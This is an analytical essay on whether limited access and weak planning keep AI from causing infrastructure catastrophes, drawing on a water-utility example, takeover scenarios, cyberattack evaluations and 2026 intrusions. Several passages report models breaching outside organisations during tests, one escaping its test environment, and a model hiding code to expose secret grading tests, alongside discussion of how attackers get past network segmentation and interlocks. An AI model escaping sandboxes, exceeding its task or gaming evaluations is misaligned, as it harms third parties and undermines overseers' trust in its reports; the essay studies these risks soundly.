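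Nobody at the utility decides at any stage to give AI control of the water supply. The first three stages don't require a change to the network, but automating the exceptions does, because an engineer has to create an account that can send commands to the controllers without an operator's approval. This is the best point to stop the process. But the request the engineer receives will probably be about pressure alarms on the night shift, and two years of good results will support it.

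The example shows how delegation could happen but gives no reason to think it must. The utility could cap the number of recommendations, hire more operators or make its staff run the station by hand once a month. Each option costs money, so the likelihood of delegation depends largely on what happens to organisations that decline to pay.

### Competition, and infrastructure without competitors

Kulveit and colleagues think companies that keep strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. A person takes years to train, but a company can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues describe AI as operating in a regulatory vacuum by comparison.

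That description doesn't fit infrastructure well. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk sectors are heavily regulated with or without AI, and a limit on chlorine in drinking water applies whether a person or a program controls the dose. But water-quality rules don't require a utility to keep staff who can run the treatment by hand, so it could follow all of them and still lose its manual skills.

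Hendrycks and colleagues see the competition to automate as a collective action problem, in which each party's decision is reasonable but the combined result is one nobody wanted. They apply this idea to the armed forces, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their analysis. Military leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction from automated weapons if they believed that holding back meant a 99% chance of losing a war. In one of their invented stories, commanders insist for years on keeping a human in the loop for major decisions, but gradually give up this rule because they don't trust their enemies to follow it. A false alarm later sets off automated retaliation on both sides. Gwern saw early signs of this drift in the American drone programme. The air force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots, and operational pressure seemed to be turning the pilots it had into rubber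 stamps.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) extends the argument to whole countries. Some states might slow the handover, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. In other countries, people really would get richer for a while, so reasonable people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and there might never be a moment when everyone recognised that something was.

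A water utility, by contrast, usually has no competitor, and its customers can't leave if it employs twice as many operators as the utility in the next county. The pressure on it comes from fixed budgets, price caps and staff shortages. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an article in the homeland-security trade press, lists operational demands and the promise of efficiency alongside competition as the reasons for adopting AI. It also describes AI as disrupting the old cycle of planning, procurement, testing and gradual integration. A utility that resists these pressures goes over budget, which is less serious than going out of business, as a trading firm does if it is too slow. The argument from competition is therefore much stronger for armies, banks and mobile networks than for water utilities.

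Utilities have taken a similar path before, though. In the 1990s they gradually began to connect their systems to the internet, and they have struggled with a deluge of cyber threats ever since. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that the pattern is repeating with AI, with higher stakes. A faulty AI model at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but a faulty AI-enabled control system at a utility could cut off the power or water. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course.

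The comparison is useful because competition can't explain most of what the utilities did. Remote logins and data links are convenient, and they exposed cities' pumps to strangers without anyone having to decide to do that. About three decades of connected utilities are good evidence that access spreads for the sake of convenience. The same history gives the worried side only weak evidence that the spread ends in disaster. In 2015, a Russian military unit hacked into Ukraine's power grid and cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people for several hours, which was serious but nowhere near a catastrophe.

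Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI also depends on infrastructure, a complication that the internet comparison understates. Data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid came to need AI to recover from a blackout, the blackout could also take down the AI.

### Eisikovits's own worry

In an essay that Scientific American reprinted as *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, Eisikovits worries mainly that people will get worse at judgments they leave to algorithms, such as who should get a loan. Eisikovits considers this a real loss, but one that humanity will survive.

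If Eisikovits is right about judgment, the same loss of practice in control rooms would tend to make the premise that AI lacks autonomous access less true over time. An operator who rarely plans a pumping schedule becomes a worse judge of the software's plans, so the operator's approval provides less protection. Letting the software act alone then seems more sensible, because by that point it is better than the operator. Each year without practice also makes it harder for people to take the job back.

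The premise is consistent with the worry, because the premise describes the AI of 2023 and the worry is about a trend. Eisikovits could also reply that control rooms are unlike loan offices, because a utility can test its operators and make them practise emergencies, whereas nobody makes a bank manager practise judging loans. This is a good reply for utilities that do so, but it relies on training and no longer on any limit of AI.

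It is harder to say whether the erosion of judgment could lead to a catastrophe. Eisikovits thinks it would only make life poorer, and the essay ends with T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Four years earlier, Christiano had used the same image to describe two ways that AI could go wrong, one gradual and one sudden, and thought that the gradual failure could lead to the sudden one.

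In Christiano's "whimper" scenario, AI gets better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as lowering reported crime, faster than it gets better at goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. People gradually lose the ability to steer society. At the utility, the software might cut the electricity bill every month by running the pumps in a way that slowly wears out the pipes.

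In Christiano's "bang" scenario, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake, and behave well as long as that is the best way to get it. Then a shock comes, such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few automated systems fail, their failures push others into conditions they were not ready for, and people can no longer run things unaided. Leaders may find that they still have formal authority over the police or the army, but that neither people nor machines carry out their orders. Christiano thought that a deliberate effort to reduce dependence on fragile machines might prevent this, but could be very expensive.

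A cascade of this kind could happen even if no AI system acted to gain influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintentional process in which small disruptions build up and weaken a society's resilience until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. Delegation only gives AI systems access, and a catastrophe also requires something to go badly wrong, either in many places or in one that many others depend on.

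Kulveit and colleagues go further than Christiano, arguing that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they can't function without people's work and cooperation. About 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century. They think that once AI does the work, this protection will disappear and humanity could permanently lose its influence over its future, even if no AI system seeks power.

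*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection is serious for a forecast in which AI replaces people in nearly every role, but much weaker for delegation at a single utility, because the utility could go through all six stages with software no better than what it bought in the first summer.

### Whether careless delegation would pay

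Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the argument. They doubt that constant human approval works, and they call the automation of whole tasks an "ever-present temptation". But they think that the more of a job AI does alone, the less people can understand and control it, and they expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using. They therefore think that market forces, with some help from regulation, will keep people in charge in most cases, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan still considered the normal-technology view correct unless a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs.

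This reply is convincing when the harm is visible and falls on whoever deployed the AI. A utility would soon stop using software that burned out a pump every week. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from transport, where accidents are fairly easy to trace to a faulty product and immediately damage the company's reputation.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets don't always correct unsafe practices. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines all competed by neglecting safety. They could do so because other people bore the consequences, and because customers and workers couldn't easily tell what was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think such races end once regulation makes companies bear the consequences, through inspections, for example, or legal liability. Social media is their modern example of a market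 that didn't correct itself. People blame its recommendation algorithms for many social problems, but researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act.

Hendrycks and colleagues also cite cases where the harm came later or fell on outsiders. Ford rushed the Pinto to market in the 1970s with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision, and a jury found the company liable only after people had burned to death. A pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had cut spending on maintenance and staff training before it leaked gas that killed thousands of people in 1984.

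Infrastructure failures can easily fit this pattern. Another invented utility uses unsupervised software that saves it $1 million a year but has a 2% chance each year of causing a regional outage. The outage would cost society $200 million, of which the utility would pay $20 million. The utility's expected loss is $400,000 a year, less than the saving, so the software is a good investment for the utility. Society's expected loss is $4 million a year, four times the saving. A manager who stays in the job for five years has about a 90% chance of leaving with an excellent record because no outage has happened yet.

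Regulation could in principle correct this by making the utility pay the full $200 million. But that bill might bankrupt a small utility, and a company can't lose more than it has, so inspecting utilities before a failure would probably do more good than holding them liable afterward.

The danger also depends on whether utilities fail separately or together. If 100 utilities each ran different software with a 2% annual risk of an outage, there would be about two outages a year, and everyone would soon learn to be more careful. If all 100 ran the same software with the same hidden fault, they would more likely than not go 30 years without an outage, and then all fail at once. Until then, buyers would see only good results. Christiano raised a similar worry, that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see the medium-sized one that would have warned them.

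The market reply also assumes slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, and acknowledged that regulation would be harder if adoption happened too fast for regulators to intervene in time. Pendleton and colleagues, writing 20 months later, describe AI as becoming essential to managing the American energy grid and think that its adoption in infrastructure is outpacing safeguards. Both statements could have been right when they were written, but if the later one is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in the market and regulators needs updating.

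Nobody in this debate has shown that the later stages are inevitable. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that AI has an internal logic that favours automation. They argue that researchers and companies could put more effort into AI that makes workers more capable, but concede that economic incentives are part of why researchers and companies don't. Pendleton and colleagues want utilities and governments to act now, before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. Price wants public programmes to keep essential skills alive through a kind of reserve force of critical workers. Such a reserve would cost money every year but be useful only in an emergency, so a utility has little reason to pay for one unless it is forced to.

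## The case that capable AI can get access without being given it

At the water utility, the scheduling software could act alone only after an engineer created an account for it. The second main reply to Eisikovits is that an AI system can take access nobody gave it if it can find software flaws, get hold of passwords or persuade people to help it. Its access then depends partly on its capability, so a lack of access isn't an independent limit on the damage it could do.

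Human hackers and con artists already gain unauthorized access to systems, and an AI with the same skills could too. A list of everything utilities have connected to AI is therefore only a minimum estimate of what AI can reach, and it might be able to reach much more.

Skill alone can't get a command past a one-way data link or a mechanical pressure switch. An AI system also needs a reason to break in, either a goal that more access would serve or an instruction from a person.

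### Why an AI system might take access

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the first possibility in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Money, computing power and influence over people are useful for almost any goal. A system that makes plans and understands the world well enough to see this may therefore try to get them, even if nobody trained it to want them.

Carlsmith didn't think this would inevitably lead to catastrophe. The estimates apply if developers can build such systems by 2070 and have strong incentives to do so, and if safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Under those conditions, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that some of the systems would seek power in ways that caused more than a trillion dollars of damage and, if that happened, a 40% chance that they would go on to take power from nearly all of humanity.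 So Carlsmith thought people would probably keep control even if AI did that much damage. These are rough personal estimates, but in them Carlsmith treats taking some access and taking enough for a catastrophe as separate events.

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. The computing power that trained the first human-level AI system would be enough to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. With ordinary human skills, that many copies could make money, recruit human allies and get control of equipment. They wouldn't need bodies of their own, because people and existing machines could act for them.

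The number of copies depends on how much computing power human-level AI needs, which Karnofsky could only estimate roughly. The scenario also requires the copies to work together against people. But a criminal who runs 1,000 copies of a hacking agent can try to break into 1,000 utilities at once, even if the copies have no goals of their own.

### Many steps and many attempts

Breaking into a control system usually takes several steps. If an AI system has the same chance *p* of success at each of *n* steps, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing the attack is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated attacks with 7 and 32 steps. For attacks of those lengths, the chances would be:

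| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing 7 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | About 1 in 4 billion |
| 90% | 48% | 3% |
| 99% | 93% | 72% |

If a system's success rate at each step rises from 50% to 90%, it completes the seven-step attack about 60 times as often. Access could therefore look secure for years and then stop being secure within one or two generations of models. Adding barriers that lengthen the attack from 7 steps to 32 would cut the chance of success from 48% to 3% for a system that succeeds 90% of the time at each step.

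Real attacks don't follow this formula closely. An agent can retry a step, which improves its chances, but a failed attempt may alert somebody. An attacker can also try many targets. With a 0.8% chance at each utility, an attacker who tried 1,000 would expect to get into about eight.

### Attackers don't have to wait for adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that AI will gain power slowly, in large part because organisations take time to adopt it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they clarified that this does not apply to misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital might spend three years deciding whether to let AI adjust a patient's drip, but a criminal gang can start using a new model on the day it comes out. This concession matters for the question of access, although their original essay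 had already treated misuse separately.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been better than any unaided person at finding certain kinds of software flaw. These tools became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could help defenders in the same way, but not automatically. They say that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that power grids, hospitals and other poorly defended systems will be at real risk.

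They also doubt that governments can keep dangerous AI away from attackers for long. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. They therefore want governments to spend heavily on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, including by using AI to look for weaknesses in power grids and hospitals before attackers find them.

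Narayanan and Kapoor's point about adoption is a problem for this plan, because defenders have to adopt AI. A utility that wants to use it has to pay for it, test it and repair whatever it finds. Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their equipment can interrupt service. The attacker has none of these problems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have done little so far to improve resilience, and blame slow policymaking for much of this.

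### Tests on industrial systems

The UK AI Security Institute's two simulated attacks test whether an AI agent can carry out a long series of different tasks without help. One is a 32-step attack on a company's network, and the other is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 did on them. The models did better when they could use more computing power during the attack. Each tenfold increase brought roughly the same improvement, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off. An attacker with more money could therefore get further with the same model.

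None of the seven models completed the industrial attack. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first frontier model to do so, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. It also completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts. Mythos succeeded only three months after the newest of the seven was released, the kind of sudden change one would expect from the arithmetic of long attacks.

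In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Frenos tested only the planning of attacks. It gave ten AI models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan the steps to a particular objective. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the models tried to build a complete attack plan. According to Sabin, three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts.

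Three other models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Frenos didn't name any of the models, and Sabin doesn't explain how these three differ from the three that did so well. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%. If these groupings are right, at least one model that anyone can download did better than these three frontier models, so limiting access to the leading companies' models would not have kept attackers from getting this ability.

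Writing a plan doesn't show that a model could carry it out, and the models had received much of the information that a real attacker would have to collect. But Frenos guided the models with a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thought that a better one would have improved their results.

The consulting firm Booz Allen went further and let AI agents operate equipment in an isolated industrial laboratory. The agents achieved every objective across eight scenarios, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. They found their way around unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, they started from a compromised point at the edge of the network and reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

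This is the strongest test result for the claim that capable AI can get access without being given it. Nobody gave the agents the kind of permission to control equipment that a utility gives its scheduling software. But the testers gave them a starting point and a target. The eight scenarios can also cover only a small part of the variety among real plants.

Booz Allen also tests models on ordinary computer networks for its *Cyber Weapon Index*. In the latest update, Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control of the test network in every attempt. The best American model scored 86 for carrying out attacks, and the best Chinese model scored 70, up from 47 for the previous Chinese leader. Many utilities run their billing and email on similar networks, so the result is relevant to the first half of an attack on a utility, though the attacker would still have to get from there to the pumps.

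Laboratory tests leave out much of what could stop a real attack. At a working plant, an operator may notice a strange reading and pull out a cable, and the drawings may be wrong because someone replaced a valve without recording it. A test can include defenders and misleading records, but it can't easily reproduce decades of undocumented repairs. Tests also leave out some of the attacker's advantages. A real attacker may have months to prepare, thousands of sites to choose from and stolen documents about each one.

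### The intrusions of 2026

Attackers broke into many infrastructure operators in 2026, but the evidence that they used AI is much stronger for some attacks than for others.

There is strong evidence that attackers used AI to break into a municipal water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, describes it as a real AI-assisted intrusion. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and Claude did most of the technical work, according to Claw Times's report on Dragos's findings. People decided to break in, but Claude identified the industrial control systems as a valuable target without anyone telling it to look for them.

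In a campaign in early July, attackers also used a system built from open-source AI agents to get into government email, a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies, according to press reports summarised in the Chinese trade article *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (CBINEWS, 2026). The attackers stole data, as well as credentials that could be used in later attacks, but CBINEWS doesn't report that they cut off anyone's electricity.

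It is less clear whether AI was used in the attacks on American water systems. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that in July, attackers hit the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement. In mid-August, CBINEWS reported that there was still no evidence of AI in the attacks. Most of the targets were small systems whose controllers were exposed to the internet and had default or weak passwords.

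A few days later, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated malware against a common type of industrial controller. They called it an active threat and thought AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to develop such tools. According to *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026), the targeted device had played a key role in the continuing attacks on water systems. The warning establishes that people used AI to write tools for attacking this kind of equipment, but not that AI had a part in the July attacks in Minnesota or that any AI system ran an attack by itself.

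The damage was limited. Attackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the time the water attacks began, hackers broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days. According to a Telegraph report cited by Sabin, the hackers were Iranian-backed and the wider power supply was unaffected. These accounts contain no evidence that the attackers used AI.

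An attack on French supermarkets did more physical damage. On 11 and 12 October, someone changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops. This caused fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food worth tens of millions of euros, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future found that a group probably connected to this unit was running AI tools on its own servers. They hadn't independently linked those servers to the French attack, so the use of AI in it is plausible but not established.

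In several of these cases, the attackers hardly needed AI. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes another campaign against controllers, which American agencies have tracked since at least March, in which the attackers did not have to exploit a software flaw. If a controller accepts commands from anyone on the internet, an AI system can reach it, but so can a person with little skill. These attacks strongly suggest that many operators lack good defences, but they are only weak evidence that AI can break through good ones.

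In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre similarly thought that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

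This gives much less reassurance about what will happen than about what is possible. Good cybersecurity practices have been available to water utilities for years. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic measures from them but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court, as Sabin recounts. Meanwhile, the number of servers running one open-source AI hacking agent doubled in a month to nearly 3,000, according to IntelFusions.

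### Models that entered real systems during tests

In all these attacks, people chose to break in and used AI as a tool. A defender of Eisikovits could say that the attacks show what hackers can reach with AI's help, but little about what AI can reach by itself. Several accidents during tests in 2026 are more relevant to that question.

In July, Anthropic confirmed that three Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests, each using a different approach (Kelley, 2026, *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*). By September, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents, which it analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos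 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Anthropic considered this behaviour misaligned. The models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

OpenAI had a similar incident. One of its models escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to complete a security evaluation. CBINEWS reported this from the company's presentation at a security conference. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the model as finding previously unknown flaws by itself and completing every stage of an intrusion into a working network. This model got out of its test environment on its own, whereas in the Anthropic cases a human mistake had opened the way to the internet.

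These incidents show that AI models can take access they weren't given, even without a human attacker. Nobody at the companies wanted the models to enter anyone else's systems, and the owners of those systems hadn't given permission. An inventory of the models' authorised connections would not have included any of this access.

These cases don't show that AI seeks access for its own purposes, as Carlsmith feared it might. The testers had asked the models to hack something, and the models went beyond what was asked. A model that broke into a control system during a task unrelated to security, such as planning maintenance, would be much more worrying. The gym agent is closer to that case, since its user had only asked about a place in a class, but the gym's booking system had no defences to overcome.

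### What defenders can still rely on

Defenders can reply that an attacker who gets into a utility's network still has to reach the control network, understand the equipment and get past whatever protects it.

The first defence is to divide the network into segments, so that someone who gets into the billing system can't also reach the pumps. This adds steps to an attack. If a one-way link lets data out of the pump network but not in, even an AI system that had taken over every office computer would have to find another route to the pumps, perhaps through a maintenance laptop or a technician it could deceive. But the link no longer protects the pumps if the utility also lets its technicians log in from home.

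The second defence is the variety of industrial equipment, which is specialised and differs from site to site, so an attacker who has learned to operate one plant may not know how to operate another. Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that the expertise and effort required have often discouraged hackers. AI weakens this defence more directly than the others. According to CBINEWS, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that obscure knowledge once limited to a few experts is now available on demand. Help Net Security reports that the security company Kaspersky thinks industrial firms are adding to this knowledge by putting their own technical problems to public AI models.

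Booz Allen's result also supports this, because its agents were working on unfamiliar systems. But variety still gives some protection when attackers understand everything, since a plan for one site won't automatically work at the next. The French supermarkets presumably had little of this protection, because one kind of change to the settings worked at hundreds of shops.

Interlocks are the third defence, and they work even if nobody detects the attack. But an interlock prevents only the dangerous state that engineers installed it to prevent. The hilltop station's pressure switch wouldn't stop an AI system from turning the pump off and letting the tank run dry. According to CBINEWS, Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI predicts that attackers will use AI to disable safety systems. That is a real concern for software-based safety systems, but much less so for mechanical ones.

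Defenders can also use AI. The American government laboratory PNNL (2026) used an AI system called ALOHA to strengthen the defences of a simulated water treatment plant. Preparing for a complex attack with more than 100 steps took three hours, whereas reconstructing such an attack alone usually takes weeks. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the UK AI Security Institute used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. Both examples fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenders benefit from knowing and controlling their own systems.

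Booz Allen found that defenses designed specifically against AI attackers cut their success by more than 95%, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. The company sells such defenses, so it has an interest in the result. Even if the figure is right, attackers will adapt once they know about them.

AI seems to be worse at defence than attack in at least one respect. In a test of models from early 2026, none passed at finding evidence of an attack (Security Today, 2026). The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence in each category. An attacker knows when it has succeeded, but a defender has to search incomplete records without knowing how many malicious events they contain. Newer models may well do better, and the test covered only detection. Utilities can also defend themselves by removing unnecessary connections,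 which they then don't need to monitor for intruders.

### Entering a network, moving equipment and causing lasting damage

The evidence that AI can get access without being given it is weaker for more serious harms. An attacker who enters a water utility's network may only read its files. One who reaches the pump's controller can turn the pump on and off, but an operator can undo that. Lasting damage would be something like a burned-out pump or a cracked pipe, which would take parts and time to repair.

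| Result | AI in a test | Real attack with established AI use | Real attack without established AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a network | Yes | Yes, at energy companies and the Mexican utility | Yes |
| Moving equipment or changing its settings | Yes, in Booz Allen's laboratory | Unclear | Yes, at American water systems |
| Causing lasting physical damage | No | No | Yes, at French supermarkets |

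The second row is unclear because the American agencies warned of AI-written tools aimed at the right kind of equipment but didn't link them to particular changes in water pressure. The third row is the most important gap in the case that AI can get access without being given it. People have caused physical damage at hundreds of sites by changing settings, and AI agents have moved equipment in a laboratory, so it would be surprising if AI couldn't do similar damage at a badly protected site. But nobody has demonstrated this yet, and a site with good interlocks would be much harder to damage.

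The rows are also less distinct than they look. Sabin points out that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. The interruption lasts longer if the operators can't run the equipment by hand. *New report urges stronger OT security...* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. A utility whose manual skills have declined through delegation would therefore suffer more from an attack by an AI system that it had never connected to its equipment.

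Lack of access still protects a site if its physical design leaves an attacker no route to the equipment or no way to damage it. Elsewhere, it protects the site only until a person or AI system is skilled enough to get in. A harder version of Booz Allen's test could change this assessment. An AI system would start outside several unfamiliar plants of different designs, with interlocks and trained staff defending them, and try to cause damage that took weeks to repair. If it succeeded at most of them, lack of access would no longer count as an independent limit. If the best models kept getting into the office networks but failed to get past the one-way links and mechanical interlocks, operators would have good evidence that these defences work even against very capable AI.

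## Whether large-scale damage needs broad judgment

Eisikovits's other argument is that AI cannot plan. This argument does not depend on access, and it fails if AI has since learned to plan or if a catastrophe doesn't require a plan.

### The length of task AI can complete

The best-known measurements of how AI agents handle long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents attempt each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes people. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

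The curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

If b is 1, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours has an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of 24 minutes or less. A long horizon therefore doesn't make an agent reliable enough to run a pumping station unsupervised. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

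METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of about three and a half minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which came out four months before Eisikovits's essay, and about five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The horizon of the leading models doubled every 131 days between 2023 and November 2025.

METR was by then running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest measurements, which use much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the main result is that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6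 months. A 40-hour horizon would be almost 700 times GPT-4's, though METR used different tasks for the two figures.

A week of programming requires choosing smaller goals along the way. METR's typical long task is something like repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem. A thousand one-hour problems in a row would still count as one-hour tasks. In a June progress report, METR (2026) also noted that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks.

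Even the problems with the measurements are evidence of planning. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also in June, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The result depended heavily on how METR counted that cheating. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that exposed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. Cheating like this makes a benchmark unreliable, but the model, like the gym-booking agent, had found a useful step that nobody suggested.

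### What the measurements leave out

The time horizon does not measure how long an AI system can work unattended. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complains that people often misread it and overstate its precision. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 was from under three hours to over twelve. In that version of the test, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

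Some models may also have been trained on the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection METR drew on for its original test, have public solutions. It is unclear how many of those tasks METR used in the test.

A more important limitation is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

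The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, said the weakness on open-ended tasks was no surprise.

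AI therefore plans well when it can check whether each step has worked, and less well when success is hard to define or slow to appear. This is only mildly reassuring about infrastructure, because most steps in an attack on a utility, such as entering a password or opening a circuit breaker, are easy to check. Keeping control of a country for years, while people try to take it back, would need far more of the judgment that the models lacked in METR's tests.

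In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it is what protects people from an AI takeover for now, but doesn't expect the gap to last forever. Unreliability is also a doubtful safeguard for infrastructure, because a mistake that ruins an agent's plan might also burn out a pump.

### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. One reason was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use for harm without anyone noticing. The report also argued that severe misalignment was unlikely and that, if it occurred, safeguards would probably stop much of the harm.

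Three METR researchers reviewed this case in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

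Anthropic's report covers safeguards that limit access, including sandboxes, which separate a model from other systems, and checks on the code that models write. The reviewers relied on something closer to Eisikovits's premise about planning, that the models aren't capable enough yet. If a lack of access were the main thing preventing a catastrophe today, the reviewers would probably have relied on the access limits instead.

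The models also already have a good deal of access, at least inside Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, wrote that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks, in a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business.

The review has limits as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The review also concerns models that might act against their developer or users, and it doesn't estimate what would happen if a grid operator gave an aligned but unreliable model control of its circuit breakers.

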